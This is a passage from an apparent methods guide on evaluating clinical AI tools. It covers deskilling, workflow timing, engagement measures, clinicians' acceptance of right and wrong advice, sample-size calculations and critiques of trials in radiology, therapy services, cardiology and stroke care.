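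The inexperienced doctors' results show how much the choice of procedures matters. Their overall rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but some did very few examinations in the last period (14, 17 and 25), and those who did the most had high rates. Giving each doctor equal weight turns the rise into a slight fall, from 31.8% to 30.1%. These doctors were also still learning, and their last period came well over a year after their first, so improvement from ordinary practice could hide a loss caused by AI.

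A three-year study from Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), has the same problem. It put AI in half of one centre's examination rooms and found no decline over time in the rooms without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this robust evidence but notes that the study team included developers of the software. The editorial also describes the Polish drop as greatest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right because the Polish study included only experienced doctors.

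*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, does find that much of the extra detection with AI consists of very small adenomas. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so it seems likelier that sicker patients went to the rooms without AI despite the researchers' matching. If so, the two sets of rooms weren't comparable in other respects either.

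The Polish centres could use existing records to test the main rival explanation, that the waiting-list patients caused the fall in detection. Other Polish centres also lost their screening work on 1 January 2022, and some of them presumably had no AI. If detection also fell at the centres without AI, the waiting-list patients are the likely cause. Monthly detection rates for the two years before installation would show whether a fall of 6 points is unusual for these 19 doctors, and whether the decline began before the software arrived.

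## Measuring workflow change and engagement

The Polish colonoscopy study lacked records of how long each inspection took. A team that arranges to collect such records before introducing an AI tool can find out how the work changed and whether clinicians and patients used the tool in a way that could have helped.

### Which interval, and whose clock

*AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a 2026 study, lists the steps a scan goes through before it helps a patient: its place in the worklist, the wait until a doctor opens it, the reading, the writing and signing of the report, the warning about an urgent finding, and the treating clinician's review of the report. Software may shorten only one of these, and answers about "reporting time" can differ widely depending on which steps people count. In the 2026 survey *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, 19 of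 21 neuroradiologists said they report an X-ray within ten minutes, while 48 of 49 clinicians said they wait more than an hour for one.

| Measure | How to collect it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | The record system logs when someone opens, saves and signs a file | Work outside the system, and phone calls taken while a file is open |
| Time and motion | An observer follows a clinician and times each task | Night shifts and rare events, because observers are expensive; people may also work differently when watched |
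| Waiting time | Subtract one logged event from another, such as X-ray taken from CT done | The reason for the wait |
| Tests ordered downstream | Count orders per 100 eligible patients in each group | Whether the patient needed the test |
| Workload scale | Clinicians fill in a questionnaire after a task or shift | The number of minutes spent |

Time stamps are the easiest of these to collect, but they can be misleading. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays in their usual way. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays using software that put urgent cases first and drafted the reports. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing its report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and the median time from the start of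 a session to the finished report fell from about 11 hours to 56 minutes.

The AI session always came second, so some of the reduction in reading time could come from seeing the images again. The hospital's image archive timed the unaided reports, but the AI platform timed the aided ones. The archive seems to have recorded times in whole minutes, which is crude for a task that may take 32 seconds.

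Faster reading explains only a small part of the ten-hour gain. Each radiologist had about 130 X-rays, so saving one and a half to two minutes on each would bring forward the typical report, about halfway down the list, by roughly two hours. Most of the remaining gain probably arose because the unaided session used a live hospital worklist, with other work in between, while the AI session used a saved set of images.

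Other results on reading time vary a lot. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, found that few studies of AI for prostate scans reported reading time, and those that did defined it differently. With AI, reading time fell from 170 to 66 seconds in one study, barely changed in another and rose slightly in a third.

### Where the saved time goes

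Faster reports help patients only if the next step in their care can use the time saved. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested this with 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue.

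| Median time from X-ray to | Ordinary days | Days with AI priority |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |

The 13 hours saved on reporting were about 1% of the 53-day wait for a scan. The ratio of times to diagnosis with and without AI priority was 0.98 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.16). Measuring only reporting time would have made the trial look successful and missed the lack of a clear effect on time to diagnosis. National guidance recommends a CT on the same day as the X-ray, but only 172 patients had one, 88 of them on days with AI priority. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next appointment. In earlier research by members of the same team, radiographers both reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight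 to CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

A tool can also create work. In the same trial, the software and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of the X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing to act on in 21,511 (81%). If a hospital made such reviews routine, that many would take nearly 900 hours at two minutes each. The reviews may be worthwhile, since the experts suspected lung cancer in 672 cases and 232 cancer diagnoses followed, but any calculation of time saved should include the hours spent on them.

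AI tools can also add work later by prompting extra tests. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, expected AI to reduce CT scanning. In their online survey, 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye assessed 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). For each X-ray, the doctors gave their own reading, then saw the software's output and answered whether they would order a CT. The share of answers that counted as a CT order rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

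Cırıl and colleagues stress that most of the increase in scans was in patients who had a pneumothorax. Their scan rate rose from 9.0% to 40.6%, compared with a rise from 7.1% to 12.8% in the other patients. But pneumothorax is much rarer in an emergency department than in their survey. If 20 patients in 1,000 had one, the same percentages would mean about 62 extra scans, 56 of them for patients without a pneumothorax.

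Even that estimate is shaky because the survey counted CT orders differently before and after the AI. Before the AI, only the answer "not sure, I would order a CT" counted, so a doctor who was certain of a pneumothorax but wanted a scan could not say so. In 30% of cases, a doctor's two answers contradicted each other. When the researchers dropped those cases, the increase in CT orders among patients without a pneumothorax shrank from 5.7 points to 0.3. Counting actual CT orders would have avoided the problem.

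### Felt workload and measured time

At the end of the survey, 80% of the same doctors said AI could reduce unnecessary CT scans, although their earlier answers suggested the opposite. People's impressions of a tool are worth collecting, but evaluators should also log how people use it.

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the original version, a high performance score means the person felt they did badly. Some studies reverse this scale, so a report has to state which direction it used before anyone averages the six ratings.

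Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, used the scale and also timed the clinicians. Sixteen kidney and pregnancy specialists assessed patients with and without software that charts a patient's risk over time and explains it. With the software, they reported less mental workload and more confidence. Their accuracy was about the same, and there was no clear difference in the time they took, though senior clinicians were slightly slower with it. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest time saving. Still, a team that used only the questionnaire could easily have reported that the software saved time.

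Lower perceived workload can be a real benefit, since exhausted clinicians leave their jobs, but evaluators need to claim it separately from any time saved.

### The learning period

New software often slows people down at first. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 185,044 routine CT reports by 74 radiologists at two Beijing hospitals that had introduced software for finding lung nodules. The study used time stamps to measure how long a junior radiologist took from loading the images to submitting the draft. Scans of other parts of the body, which the software didn't cover, served as the comparison in a difference-in-differences analysis.

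| Average drafting time, in minutes | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen Hospital, chest scans | 9.2 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Anzhen Hospital, other scans | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Changgung Hospital, chest scans | 6.1 | 7.2 | No data |
| Changgung Hospital, other scans | 7.7 | 7.9 | No data |

At Anzhen, the software saved 0.7 minutes per report in the first year and 2.7 minutes in the second, compared with the other scans. At Changgung, which started later, drafting took 0.9 minutes longer (interval from 0.3 minutes faster to 2.1 minutes slower). A study that stopped after a year would have missed most of the gain at Anzhen, and the data are too limited to tell whether Changgung later saw a similar gain.

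Liu and colleagues report that drafting became 0.86 minutes slower across the two hospitals combined, but this is probably because the mix of reports changed. Before the launch, 79% of the chest reports came from Changgung, where drafting was faster. Afterwards, 75% came from Anzhen, where it was slower. That shift alone would have raised the average from 6.7 to 8.4 minutes, even if neither hospital's speed had changed. Teams should therefore estimate the effect within each site before combining sites.

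The results should report the learning period separately, with its length fixed in advance, such as each clinician's first three months or first 100 uses. Counting from when each clinician starts using the tool also accounts for staff who join later. Leaving this period out would hide the time lost to learning, which comes to 150 hours for a hospital that loses 0.9 minutes on each of 10,000 scans.

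The Beijing study timed only the junior doctors' drafts, so it would miss any extra time seniors spent correcting them if juniors relied on the software. The study also excluded drafts that took under half a minute because the researchers assumed they were logging errors. That cutoff is sensible for chest scans reported without AI, but a genuine report can take less than half a minute when software drafts it. The same rule would have discarded nearly half of the AI-assisted reports in the Singapore X-ray study.

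### OrthoPilot: 8,240 patients in one hospital

OrthoPilot is a system built around a language model for patients with bone, joint and muscle problems. It searches the hospital's records and the medical literature, then proposes diagnoses, orders, surgical plans and discharge documents for doctors to check. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, tested it at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai from September 2025 to April 2026. A computer randomly assigned 8,240 inpatients to care with or without it.

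| | Without OrthoPilot | With OrthoPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per bed over eight months | 11.90 | 13.06 |
| Doctors' mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 65 | 49 |
| Doctors' effort | 67 | 49 |
| Doctors' time pressure | 63 | 58 |
| Nurses' documentation time (questionnaire score) | 3.93 | 2.95 |
| Nurses' response time to patients' queries (questionnaire score) | 2.61 | 2.57 |
| Patients satisfied with the amount of information | 56% | 66% |

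Patients in the OrthoPilot group also had shorter stays. Doctors spent less time on notes and discharge summaries, but no less on entering orders. In a questionnaire that 95% of patients answered, ratings were higher for explanations but no different for the staff's patience or attitude. These mixed ratings are reassuring, because general enthusiasm for the new system would probably have raised all of them.

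The headline result, 9.7% more cases per bed, is harder to accept. The trial randomised patients within one hospital, so separate cases-per-bed figures make sense only if each group had its own beds, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they divided the beds. The result also depends on length of stay, since shorter stays produce more cases per bed if the beds are equally full. Over the trial's 242 days, the two groups' figures correspond to one case per bed every 20.3 days and every 18.5 days.

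The groups may also have competed for operating slots. Suppose the number of slots is fixed and patients wait an average of four days. OrthoPilot gets its patients' paperwork ready sooner, so they move up the queue and wait three days, which pushes the others back to five. The trial would show a two-day benefit, but if the hospital gave the tool to everyone, the average wait would still be four days. A stepped-wedge trial would come closer to measuring the hospital's gain, although wards that share operating theatres could still compete.

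The workload results come from 42 doctors who rated their work under both conditions and knew which condition they were rating. Doctors recorded their documentation time on forms, although the record system could have logged it. Two of the exclusion criteria, incomplete records and a stay of under 24 hours, may become apparent only after randomisation and could depend on whether the patient had OrthoPilot.

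A bigger sample at Ruijin would not show what happens at other hospitals. OrthoPilot's underlying model was trained on 21 years of Ruijin's own records, and when Li and colleagues tested OrthoPilot on stored cases from 60 other Chinese hospitals, its diagnostic accuracy ranged from 46% to 94%. The time it saves could vary as widely, but the trial measured that at only one hospital. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown any lasting benefit after patients go home.

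The trial supports the narrower but still useful conclusion that, at a hospital whose records trained the system, doctors found the work less demanding and patients felt better informed.

### From access to correct acceptance

If a trial finds no benefit, the team needs to know whether clinicians ignored the tool or followed it to no effect. The word "use" is too vague to distinguish the two. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 visits to a clinic.

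| Stage | What the team checks | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The clinician could have used the tool | 900 |
| Exposure | The output appeared on the screen | 600 |
| Reading | The clinician opened it for long enough to read it | 300 |
| Acceptance | The final plan followed the advice | 240 |
| Correct acceptance | The final plan followed the advice, and the advice was right | 190 |

The acceptance rate is 80% when calculated over the outputs that clinicians read, 40% over those that appeared and 24% over all visits. Vendors usually quote the 80%. The log can supply the early stages, but an opened window doesn't prove that anyone read it, and clicks are ambiguous too. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, senior clinicians queried the software's data more than juniors did, apparently because they were testing its reasoning. Measuring acceptance also requires a record of the clinician's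 plan before the output appeared. Otherwise, a clinician who had already decided to order the recommended test counts as having followed the advice.

Judging the last stage requires reviewers who can determine whether the advice was right without seeing what the clinician did. Suppose they do this for 200 pieces of advice from each of two wards and find that the tool was right 160 times on each ward.

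| | Ward A: followed | Ward A: not followed | Ward B: followed | Ward B: not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 152 | 8 | 128 | 32 |
| Tool wrong | 8 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 160 | 40 |

Suppose two wards each receive 200 pieces of advice from a tool that is right 80% of the time, and both accept 80% of the advice. Ward A's staff follow 95% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. Ward B's staff follow 80% of each, so their acceptance doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. If rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision and rejecting right advice leads to the wrong one, Ward A makes 184 right decisions (92%) and Ward B makes 136 (68%). Ward B would reach 80% if it always followed the tool. With this tool and an 80% acceptance rate, the share of right decisions could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

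A report should give both the share of right advice that clinicians followed and the share of wrong advice that they followed. The gap between the two measures how well clinicians tell right advice from wrong. The gap was small in the Kano study, where health workers followed roughly 36% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 30% of the rest.

The Sridharan study shows how hard it is to interpret radiologists' acceptance of AI findings without a reference diagnosis. Radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings from 47% of the X-rays and added a finding it had missed to 3%. The removals suggest that they were checking its marks. The low rate of additions could mean that the software misses little, or that radiologists had stopped searching the parts of the image it left unmarked.

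### Why reliance needs the tool's errors

The Turkish pneumothorax survey provides no data for the bottom row of the table, because Cırıl and colleagues used only X-rays on which the software was right. It marked every pneumothorax and left every other image unmarked. A doctor who obeys the software without looking and a doctor who checks each mark carefully would both have followed correct advice every time.

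The survey shows that doctors respond to a correct mark from the software. Among X-rays with a small pneumothorax, doctors answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and in 211 of those cases (62%) they wanted a CT after seeing the mark. Cırıl and colleagues also report that the share of small pneumothoraces "captured" rose from 55% to 85%. But they counted a case as captured if the doctor had recognised it at first or ordered a CT afterwards, so the share could not fall, whatever the software showed.

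Wrong output would probably have influenced the same doctors. For patients without a pneumothorax, doctors initially wanted 164 scans and rightly dropped 57 of them after the software showed nothing. If the software had missed a small pneumothorax, a doctor might have been reassured in the same way and sent an ill patient home. Some products often miss small pneumothoraces. Cırıl and colleagues cite a comparison of commercial tools in which sensitivity for them ranged from 9% to 86%. They state that their own study can't address automation bias.

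A simulation can include wrong outputs on purpose, ideally of the same kind and at about the same rate as the tool produces in practice, because doctors who see an error on every third image will be more suspicious than they would be at work. Evaluators can't plant errors in live care, so reviewers have to find the ones that occur. Evaluators need roughly 100 wrong outputs to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often clinicians follow wrong advice. If the tool is wrong one time in ten, reviewers must check about 1,000 outputs, and more if each clinician contributes many outputs.

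### Patients who start, attend and finish

Measures of patient engagement also need clearly defined denominators. Attendance is the share of offered appointments that a patient keeps. Dropout means leaving before the planned end, and completion means reaching a point the team set in advance. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review, found that studies defined engagement differently, from weekly use to clinic attendance, and that completion in randomised trials ranged from about 50% to 85%.

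These percentages usually leave out people who never began. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) offered American adults a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The control group got a chatbot with the same underlying model and minimal instructions.

| Stage | Number | Share of people randomised |
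|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 5,960 people | 100% |
| Started | 1,656 people | 28% |
| Included in the analysis | 802 people | 13% |
| Finished the preparation | 500 conversations | At most 8% |
| Answered the survey afterwards | 460 conversations | At most 8% |
| Answered the survey after 14 days | 95 conversations | At most 2% |

Tan and colleagues report a completion rate of 58%, which is the 500 finished conversations divided by the 866 they analysed. They also found that 74% of users of the full chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57% of the control group. But they excluded people whose conversations were empty or not about health, and what people type may depend on which chatbot they got. The analysis included 50% of those who started with the full chatbot and 42% of those who started with the control. The result describes people who engaged, so it can't show what offering the chatbot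 would do for everyone.

Recruitment can shrink a sample just as much. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, a 2026 study of the chatbot Wysa for people referred to mental health care, assessed 2,161 patients, randomised 76 and had 46 at follow-up.

### Two studies in therapy services

Eleos Health sells a platform that transcribes therapy sessions, gives therapists feedback on their technique and drafts the notes. *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* (Sadeh-Sharvit, Del Camp and colleagues, 2023) tested it at a clinic in Missouri with 47 adults who had depression or anxiety. Some of the researchers were affiliated with Eleos Health.

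| | With the platform | Usual therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 23 | 24 |
| Therapists | 6 | 8 |
| Sessions attended in two months | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Time until the therapist filed the note | 14 hours | 69 hours |
| Depression score (PHQ-9): start, one month, two months | 9.1, 7.8, 6.0 | 8.4, 5.9, 6.7 |
| Anxiety score (GAD-7): start, one month, two months | 8.3, 6.6, 5.9 | 7.6, 5.9, 7.0 |

The 55-hour difference measures how long notes waited, not how long therapists spent writing them, so it can't support a claim of reduced workload. The difference is probably real, though. The published test statistic (−0.73) doesn't fit its p-value of under 0.001, but the averages and their spread imply a value of about −7, so the published figure probably has a misplaced decimal point.

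The larger problem is that the trial randomised patients but let therapists choose their group, the confound discussed in the previous section. Six therapists who like new software may also file notes promptly and book weekly appointments. The trial reports the number of sessions attended, not the share of offered sessions attended, so frequent booking alone could explain the higher attendance.

Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that therapy with the platform was more effective than usual therapy. Only 16 patients in each group provided outcome data. The effect sizes reported as "large" (0.82 for depression and 0.78 for anxiety) describe the change within the platform group, and their intervals include zero. The test comparing the two groups' changes was not significant for either score. After one month the usual-therapy group had the lower depression score,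 so the platform's advantage depends entirely on the second month.

The NHS study is far larger but was not randomised. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage and colleagues, 2023) examined the Limbic Access intake assistant in NHS Talking Therapies, and its authors worked for the company that makes the assistant. It reported shorter clinical assessments, fewer dropouts and more recoveries with the assistant. But the study did not match the services, which may differ in staff, waiting lists and how ill their patients are. The shorter assessments also depend on patients answering questions beforehand, so patients spend some of the time that clinicians save.

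Rollwage and colleagues measure how often a service moves patients to a more or less intensive treatment, a measure other evaluations also use. They treat these moves as a sign that the initial assessment was wrong, but count only patients who finished treatment, so dropout can make a service look more accurate. For example, two services might each put 20 of 100 patients in a treatment that is too light. One moves all 20, a rate of 20%. The other loses 15 of them to dropout and moves the remaining 5, which is 6% of the 85 who finish. Both made the same number of mistakes, but the second service's measured error rate is less than a third of the first's.

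The other measure is reliable recovery. For depression, a patient's PHQ-9 score must fall by at least 6 points and end below the clinical cut-off of 10. A drop from 15 to 9 counts as recovery, but a drop from 24 to 11 does not, even though it is more than twice as large. A service with milder cases will therefore tend to report more recoveries, even if its treatment is no better.

Newer work reports larger differences in engagement, but its design is no stronger. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (2025) studied a tool that NHS patients in group therapy used between sessions. Dropout was 23 percentage points lower than in the control group, with an odds ratio of 0.32. Those figures would fit dropout of about 42% in the control group and 19% among patients using the tool. The 2025 chatbot review reports this as a decrease "by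 23%", which, read as a relative decrease from 42%, would put dropout at about 32%. Patients weren't randomised, so their motivation may account for some of the difference.

The same study also correlates how much material patients completed with how well they did, and the chatbot review describes similar findings, such as larger improvements among people who used Wysa at least twice a week. Such comparisons can't show that more use helps, because getting better can also lead people to keep using a tool.

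Suppose 200 people receive a therapy app that does nothing. Within two weeks, 100 of them start to feel better for other reasons, and 80 of these keep using the app, perhaps because they now have the energy. Only 30 of the other 100 keep using it. Two months later, 70% of the early improvers and 20% of the others have recovered. That means 62 of the 110 people who kept using the app have recovered (56%), compared with 28 of the 90 who didn't (31%), so the app looks effective. The same comparison can make an app look worse than it is if people stop using it once they feel well. Comparing everyone who was offered the app with a randomly chosen group who weren't would correctly show no benefit, provided the team also follows up the people who never opened it.

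## Choosing patient outcomes that a study can detect

Logs of use and attendance show whether a tool had a chance to help patients. To learn whether it did, a team has to measure something that happens to patients, and the choice of measure largely determines how many patients the study needs. For the same tool, 3,000 patients might be enough to detect a drop in clinicians' errors, while detecting an improvement in how patients fare could take 600,000.

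### The sample-size formula

Suppose a share p₁ of the comparison group has the outcome, the tool lowers that share to p₂, and each group has n patients. The difference that a study observes will vary by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)

By the usual 5% rule, a difference is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all studies would fall short through bad luck. Most teams want 80% power, meaning that four out of five such studies would detect the difference. For that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

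n per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared, before rounding. For 90% power the multiplier is 10.5. For a score, such as a depression questionnaire, the formula is n = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)².

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the care plan | 40% | 35% | 1,500 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
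| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
| Death or admission | 0.4% | 0.32% | 88,000 |
| Depression score (standard deviation 6) | Average | 1.5 points lower | 250 |

Because the formula squares the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients required. Rarer outcomes also require more patients. In the last two percentage rows, the tool prevents 20% of bad outcomes, but death or admission is a fifth as common as treatment failure and requires five times as many patients. By the same formula, confirming the 12% drop in interval cancers in the MASAI mammography trial would take about 580,000 women per group.

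These sample sizes assume that patients' outcomes are independent and that every patient completes follow-up. Researchers who randomise clinicians have to multiply the sample size by the design effect, and all researchers have to divide it by the share of patients they expect to complete follow-up. With a design effect of 2.8 and a tenth of patients lost, 2,300 per group becomes about 7,200.

The weak point in a study's plan is usually the assumed effect. A team that can enroll 5,000 patients can make its plan look adequate by assuming that the tool halves the rate of treatment failure. Few tools have an effect that large, and a second calculation shows why.

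### From a flagged error to a prevented harm

Suppose that patients do badly after 200 of 10,000 clinic visits, and that 60 of those cases stem from an error that software could catch. Most of the 200 patients do badly because their illness would have worsened whatever the clinician decided.

| Bad outcomes in 10,000 visits | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 200 |
| Stem from an error | 60 |
| The tool flags the error | 42 |
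| The clinician acts on the flag | 21 |
| The changed treatment prevents the outcome | About 10 |

In this example, the tool catches 70% of the errors, clinicians act on half of the flags, and the better treatment works half the time. Each of these rates is respectable, but the rate of bad outcomes falls only from 2.0% to 1.9%, and detecting that difference takes about 300,000 visits per group.

A much smaller trial would probably miss the effect, and any significant result would be misleading. With 2,300 patients per group, enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, the chance of a significant result is about 6%, barely more than for a tool with no effect. The observed difference would have to be at least 0.8 percentage points, eight times the true difference, to be significant, and about a quarter of the significant results would point the wrong way. So if a trial of 5,000 patients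 shows no significant difference in treatment failure, a tool like this one may still work, and if it shows a large benefit, the benefit is almost certainly exaggerated.

A study can concentrate the effect by running the tool silently in the comparison group and comparing only the patients it flags in each group. Suppose it flags 1,500 of the 10,000 visits, and 70 of these end badly without the tool's help and 60 with it. To detect that difference, each group would need about 14,600 flagged visits, drawn from about 98,000 visits. This works only if the flagged patients in the two groups are alike, which was doubtful in the Saudi sepsis trial.

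The team could also count only the bad outcomes that stem from an error, which fall from 60 to 50 per 10,000 visits. That takes about 86,000 visits per group, but judges then have to decide which outcomes stem from errors, and they will sometimes disagree. Alternatively, the team could make sure before the trial starts that clinicians will act on every flag. If that prevented 20 bad outcomes per 10,000 visits instead of 10, the trial would need about 73,000 visits per group.

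### Five kinds of outcome

| Outcome | When it is defensible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard event, such as death or a stroke | Events are common among the patients enrolled, or the tool acts on them directly | Very large samples |
| Composite of several events | The parts matter about equally to patients, and the tool should reduce all of them | One frequent part can dominate |
| Symptom or function score | The tool is meant to change how patients feel or cope | Patients may know their group, and some never answer |
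| Surrogate outcome | Trials of similar treatments have tied a change in it to a change in health | The tool may change the marker without helping the patient |
| Process outcome | The claim is about the process, or earlier trials have tied that step to health | The last steps remain untested |

A composite outcome counts patients who have at least one of several events. It can reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but only if the tool affects every event. Suppose a tool cuts admissions from 1% to 0.8%, which takes 35,000 patients per group to detect. If the composite adds an event that is equally common and also falls by a fifth, the trial needs 17,300 per group. If it instead adds an event that occurs in 3% of patients and that the tool doesn't affect, the trial needs 147,000. A long list of events can therefore leave a trial unable to detect the tool's effect. A composite can also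 mislead, because a "26% reduction in death, stroke or readmission" may consist almost entirely of fewer readmissions.

Studies can also combine events by counting the days each patient spends alive and out of hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis trial that used this measure with 598 patients in one American emergency department. Over 28 days, patients averaged 24.1 such days with the alert and 22.5 without it. Almost every patient contributes information to this measure, whereas only those who die contribute to a death count. However, a hospital can improve the figure by discharging people early.

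Symptom scores need the fewest patients, and teams can reduce the number further by also measuring the score at the start. If the starting score correlates with the final one at 0.5, adjusting for it cuts the 250 patients needed per group by a quarter. Converting the score into "recovered" or "not recovered" raises the number needed. If half the comparison group recovers, the same 1.5-point benefit raises recovery to about 60%, and detecting that takes 400 patients per group. But a 1.5-point average difference on a questionnaire can also occur because patients are pleased to have the new software, and a larger sample does not correct that bias.

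Surrogate outcomes have the worst record. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict death, until a trial showed that some of the drugs raised the death rate. A surrogate can fail even if it predicts the outcome well, because the treatment may also do harm in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue that medical AI is repeating the mistake that medicine confronted in the 1990s, by improving diagnosis and prognosis without examining what happens to patients afterwards.

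Trials of the AI-read electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) show how hard it is to detect an effect on patient outcomes. Several trials used it to find people whose heart pumps weakly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 randomised trials, lists one from Taiwan with 13,631 patients in which the software raised new diagnoses by about half. The trial's paper, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), reports that 4.3% of patients with the software died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of those without it. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 1.00 (interval 0.84 to 1.17).

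This doesn't prove that the extra diagnoses were worthless, since drugs for a weak heart take more than 30 days to show a benefit, and few patients gained a diagnosis. In a similar American trial, new diagnoses rose from 1.6% to 2.1%, or five more per 1,000 patients. If treatment saved one in ten of those extra patients, and 2% of all patients would otherwise die, detecting the drop in deaths would take about 1.2 million patients per group. For this kind of tool, it makes sense to rely on drug trials for the benefit of treatment, and to check that the newly diagnosed patients get the drugs and resemble the patients in those trials.

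Blood pressure is a better surrogate, because many drug trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Ong and colleagues pooled three trials of AI-based phone apps and found that systolic pressure fell 3.2 mm Hg more with the apps, though they rated the certainty of that evidence as low.

Some process outcomes deserve similar trust. In another Taiwanese trial in the same review, with 43,234 patients, AI reading of ECGs cut the time from hospital arrival to reopening a blocked heart artery by 14 minutes. Doctors already know that delaying this treatment destroys heart muscle. There is no comparable evidence that better scores for clinic notes save lives.

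### Trials that found fewer deaths or strokes

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested software that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two Taiwanese hospitals. Physicians got a warning when a patient in the alert group scored above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. About one in ten of the hospitals' patients scored that high.

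Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit came mainly from the high-risk patients (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.90), as one would expect from an alert that fires only for them. The software could classify patients in both groups from their ECGs, so the study could compare only the patients it flagged.

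The effect is still uncertain. The formula gives about 12,000 patients per group to detect a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, and this trial had about 8,000 per group. A few more deaths in the alert group would have made the result non-significant. A significant result from a trial that is somewhat too small also tends to overstate the benefit. Among high-risk patients, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which is probably about 19 deaths in the control group and one or two in the alert group. No alert could plausibly prevent nine in ten cardiac deaths, so chance must explain part of that difference.

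It is also unclear how the alert worked. According to The Educated Patient, the message to physicians said only that the ECG showed a high risk of death and ended: "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions." High-risk patients in the alert group got more intensive care, so competition for scarce beds may have exaggerated the benefit. Several of the researchers could also profit if the software is used outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

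The stroke trial GOLDEN BRIDGE II tested much more specific advice. Its software analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments from the guidelines. The trial, reported in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues, 2026), randomised 77 Chinese hospitals, 38 of them to use the software. The hospitals enrolled 21,603 patients within seven days of an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). The main outcome combined new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease within three months.

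| | With the software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,054 | 10,549 |
| New vascular event within 3 months | 320 (2.9%) | 416 (3.9%) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 440 (4.0%) | 576 (5.5%) |
| Recommended care delivered | 91.4% | 89.8% |

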